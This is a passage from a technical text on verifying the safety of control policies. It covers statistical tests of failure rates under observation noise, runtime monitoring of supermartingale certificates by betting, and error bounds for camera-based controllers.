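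GS and colleagues usually test nine combinations of observation and action noise and want all nine bounds to hold together with 90% confidence. They therefore divide the 10% chance of error by nine, which gives each bound about 98.9% confidence. A policy passes a combination if its bound is at most 5%.

The table shows the observed failure rates of two policies on SafetyCar, a simulated driving task, with noise only in the observations. One policy was trained with PPO and the other with TRPO-Lagrangian, a method that also penalizes safety costs.

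| Observation noise | PPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 4.6% |
| Normal, 0.05 | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| Uniform, 0.05 | 64.8% | 56.2% |
| "Adversarial", 0.06 | 20.2% | 4.7% |

The PPO policy fails the test even without noise, with an upper bound of 20.4%. All its failures in the unperturbed episodes came from exceeding the safety limit. It completed the task in every one of those episodes, so it would have passed a test of task performance alone.

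The "adversarial" results do not establish a worst case. GS and colleagues say only that these errors are limited in each component and generated without access to the policy's parameters or gradients, and they do not describe any search for harmful errors. A real adversary with a budget of 0.06 could copy any sequence of uniform errors up to 0.05, so it should cause at least as many failures as uniform noise. The table shows far fewer, so the two kinds of noise use different scales, the adversary is very weak, or both.

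Results near the 5% threshold also need care. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy fails without noise (bound of 5.1%) but passes with normal action noise of 0.05 (bound of 4.9%). The observed failure rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is within sampling error, so the noise probably did not make the policy safer.

The bounds on reward are too loose to be useful. The same policy earned an average reward of 23 without noise, but its lower bound was −277. The inequality behind this bound uses only the range of possible rewards, and the published figures imply an assumed range of about 20,000.

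This approach only requires episodes to be independent of each other. Within an episode, errors can depend on each other in any way and can include a constant bias. Tests on the real machine would therefore cover its actual noise without a model of it, as long as future conditions match the test conditions. GS and colleagues tested with simulated noise, so their results apply to a real sensor only if its errors resemble the simulated ones. A change outside the noise model can matter more than the noise itself. When they slightly changed the layout of the SafetyCar course, the PPO policy's failure rate without noise rose to 91%.

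### Monitoring a certificate during operation

Conditions can change after testing, so it also helps to check the assumptions while the controller is running. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) does this by tracking the value of a certificate V along the system's path. V only has to fall on average, so a single rise does not show that the certificate is invalid. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence by betting against the certificate.

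The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. At each step it stakes a share λ of its wealth, and the change in V then determines a score W, which is positive if V fell by less than the certificate requires. The monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW and raises an alarm if the result reaches 20. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can increase the wealth on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

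In one example, a robot moves 1 cm towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back 1 cm with probability 1/4. V, the distance to the target, should fall by 0.5 cm per step on average. A slip scores 0.75 and a forward step −0.25, which average to zero at the expected slip rate. With a constant stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. The wealth gradually shrinks if the robot slips at the expected rate. If it starts to slip on half its steps, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

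An alarm is evidence that the certificate's condition no longer holds, but it does not mean the robot is about to fail. If the slip probability rises from 25% to 30%, V still falls by 0.4 cm per step on average, so the robot still arrives, and only the proven bound on its arrival time is no longer valid.

Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of setting the stake from past scores. One gives more weight to recent scores, one gives more weight to scores from nearby states, and one weights all scores equally. The table shows how many of 50 runs led to an alarm.

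| System and change | Steps that violate the condition | Equal weight | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear system, control input reduced by 5% | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear system, control input reduced by 20% | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The monitor can thus miss a violation present at every step if its effect is small compared with the noise. Even the 20% reduction took a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations to detect, depending on the method. The guaranteed detection time grows with the inverse square of the average score, so a violation half as strong can take four times as long. A monitor this slow can reveal gradual wear but cannot prevent a crash in the first few seconds after a sensor fails.

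The method also assumes that the monitor observes the true state. If the monitor uses the same faulty sensor as the policy, it may miss the fault. With a constant sensor error of −0.2 m, the cart stops approaching the mark when it is still 0.2 m away, where its sensor reads zero. A monitor using this sensor would report that the cart had reached its goal. Detecting observation errors in this way therefore requires a second, independent measurement.

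### Camera-based controllers

A policy that uses camera images receives thousands of numbers, and ordinary changes in a scene alter many of them at once. For example, an 84 × 84 image might show a vertical white line, one pixel wide, on a black background. If the camera moves and the line shifts sideways by one pixel, 168 pixels switch between black and white, a Euclidean error of about 13. Erasing the line changes only 84 pixels, an error of about 9. Any norm ball around the original image that contains the shifted image therefore also contains an all-black image, from which no policy could tell where the line is.

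An alternative is to bound the error in what a perception network estimates from the image, as Lin, Pinto and Bansal did in 2025 for the position and heading of their taxiing aircraft. Their original controller was provably safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the measured errors. Setting the bound for one of these two quantities to the largest error across 935 independently sampled images is enough to claim 99.68% coverage for that quantity with 95% confidence.

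Camera errors are rarely independent. A video of one taxi run at sunset contains hundreds of images but only one example of that light. A shadow that shifts the estimate in one image will probably shift it in the next, so the error can act like a constant bias. The error limits can also hold less often in some states than in others. If only 0.3% of the images come from near the runway's edge, the limits could fail for all of them and still cover 99.7% of errors overall. The designer therefore needs separate data for the dangerous states and for each kind of weather and light.

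Mestres and colleagues leave to future work the errors from Kalman filters and from SLAM, in which a robot maps its surroundings while locating itself. Their robot test used a motion-capture system, which avoided the problem.

Error limits measured on ordinary images also do not cover attacks, such as the optimized image changes that made the surgical robot policies fail. A designer can bound how far an attack of a given size can move the perception network's estimate, and add this to the limit on its ordinary error. The bound must hold for every image the camera could take, so checking it on recorded images is not enough. A Lipschitz constant for the perception network would cover all images, but the resulting error limit may be too large for any controller to tolerate.
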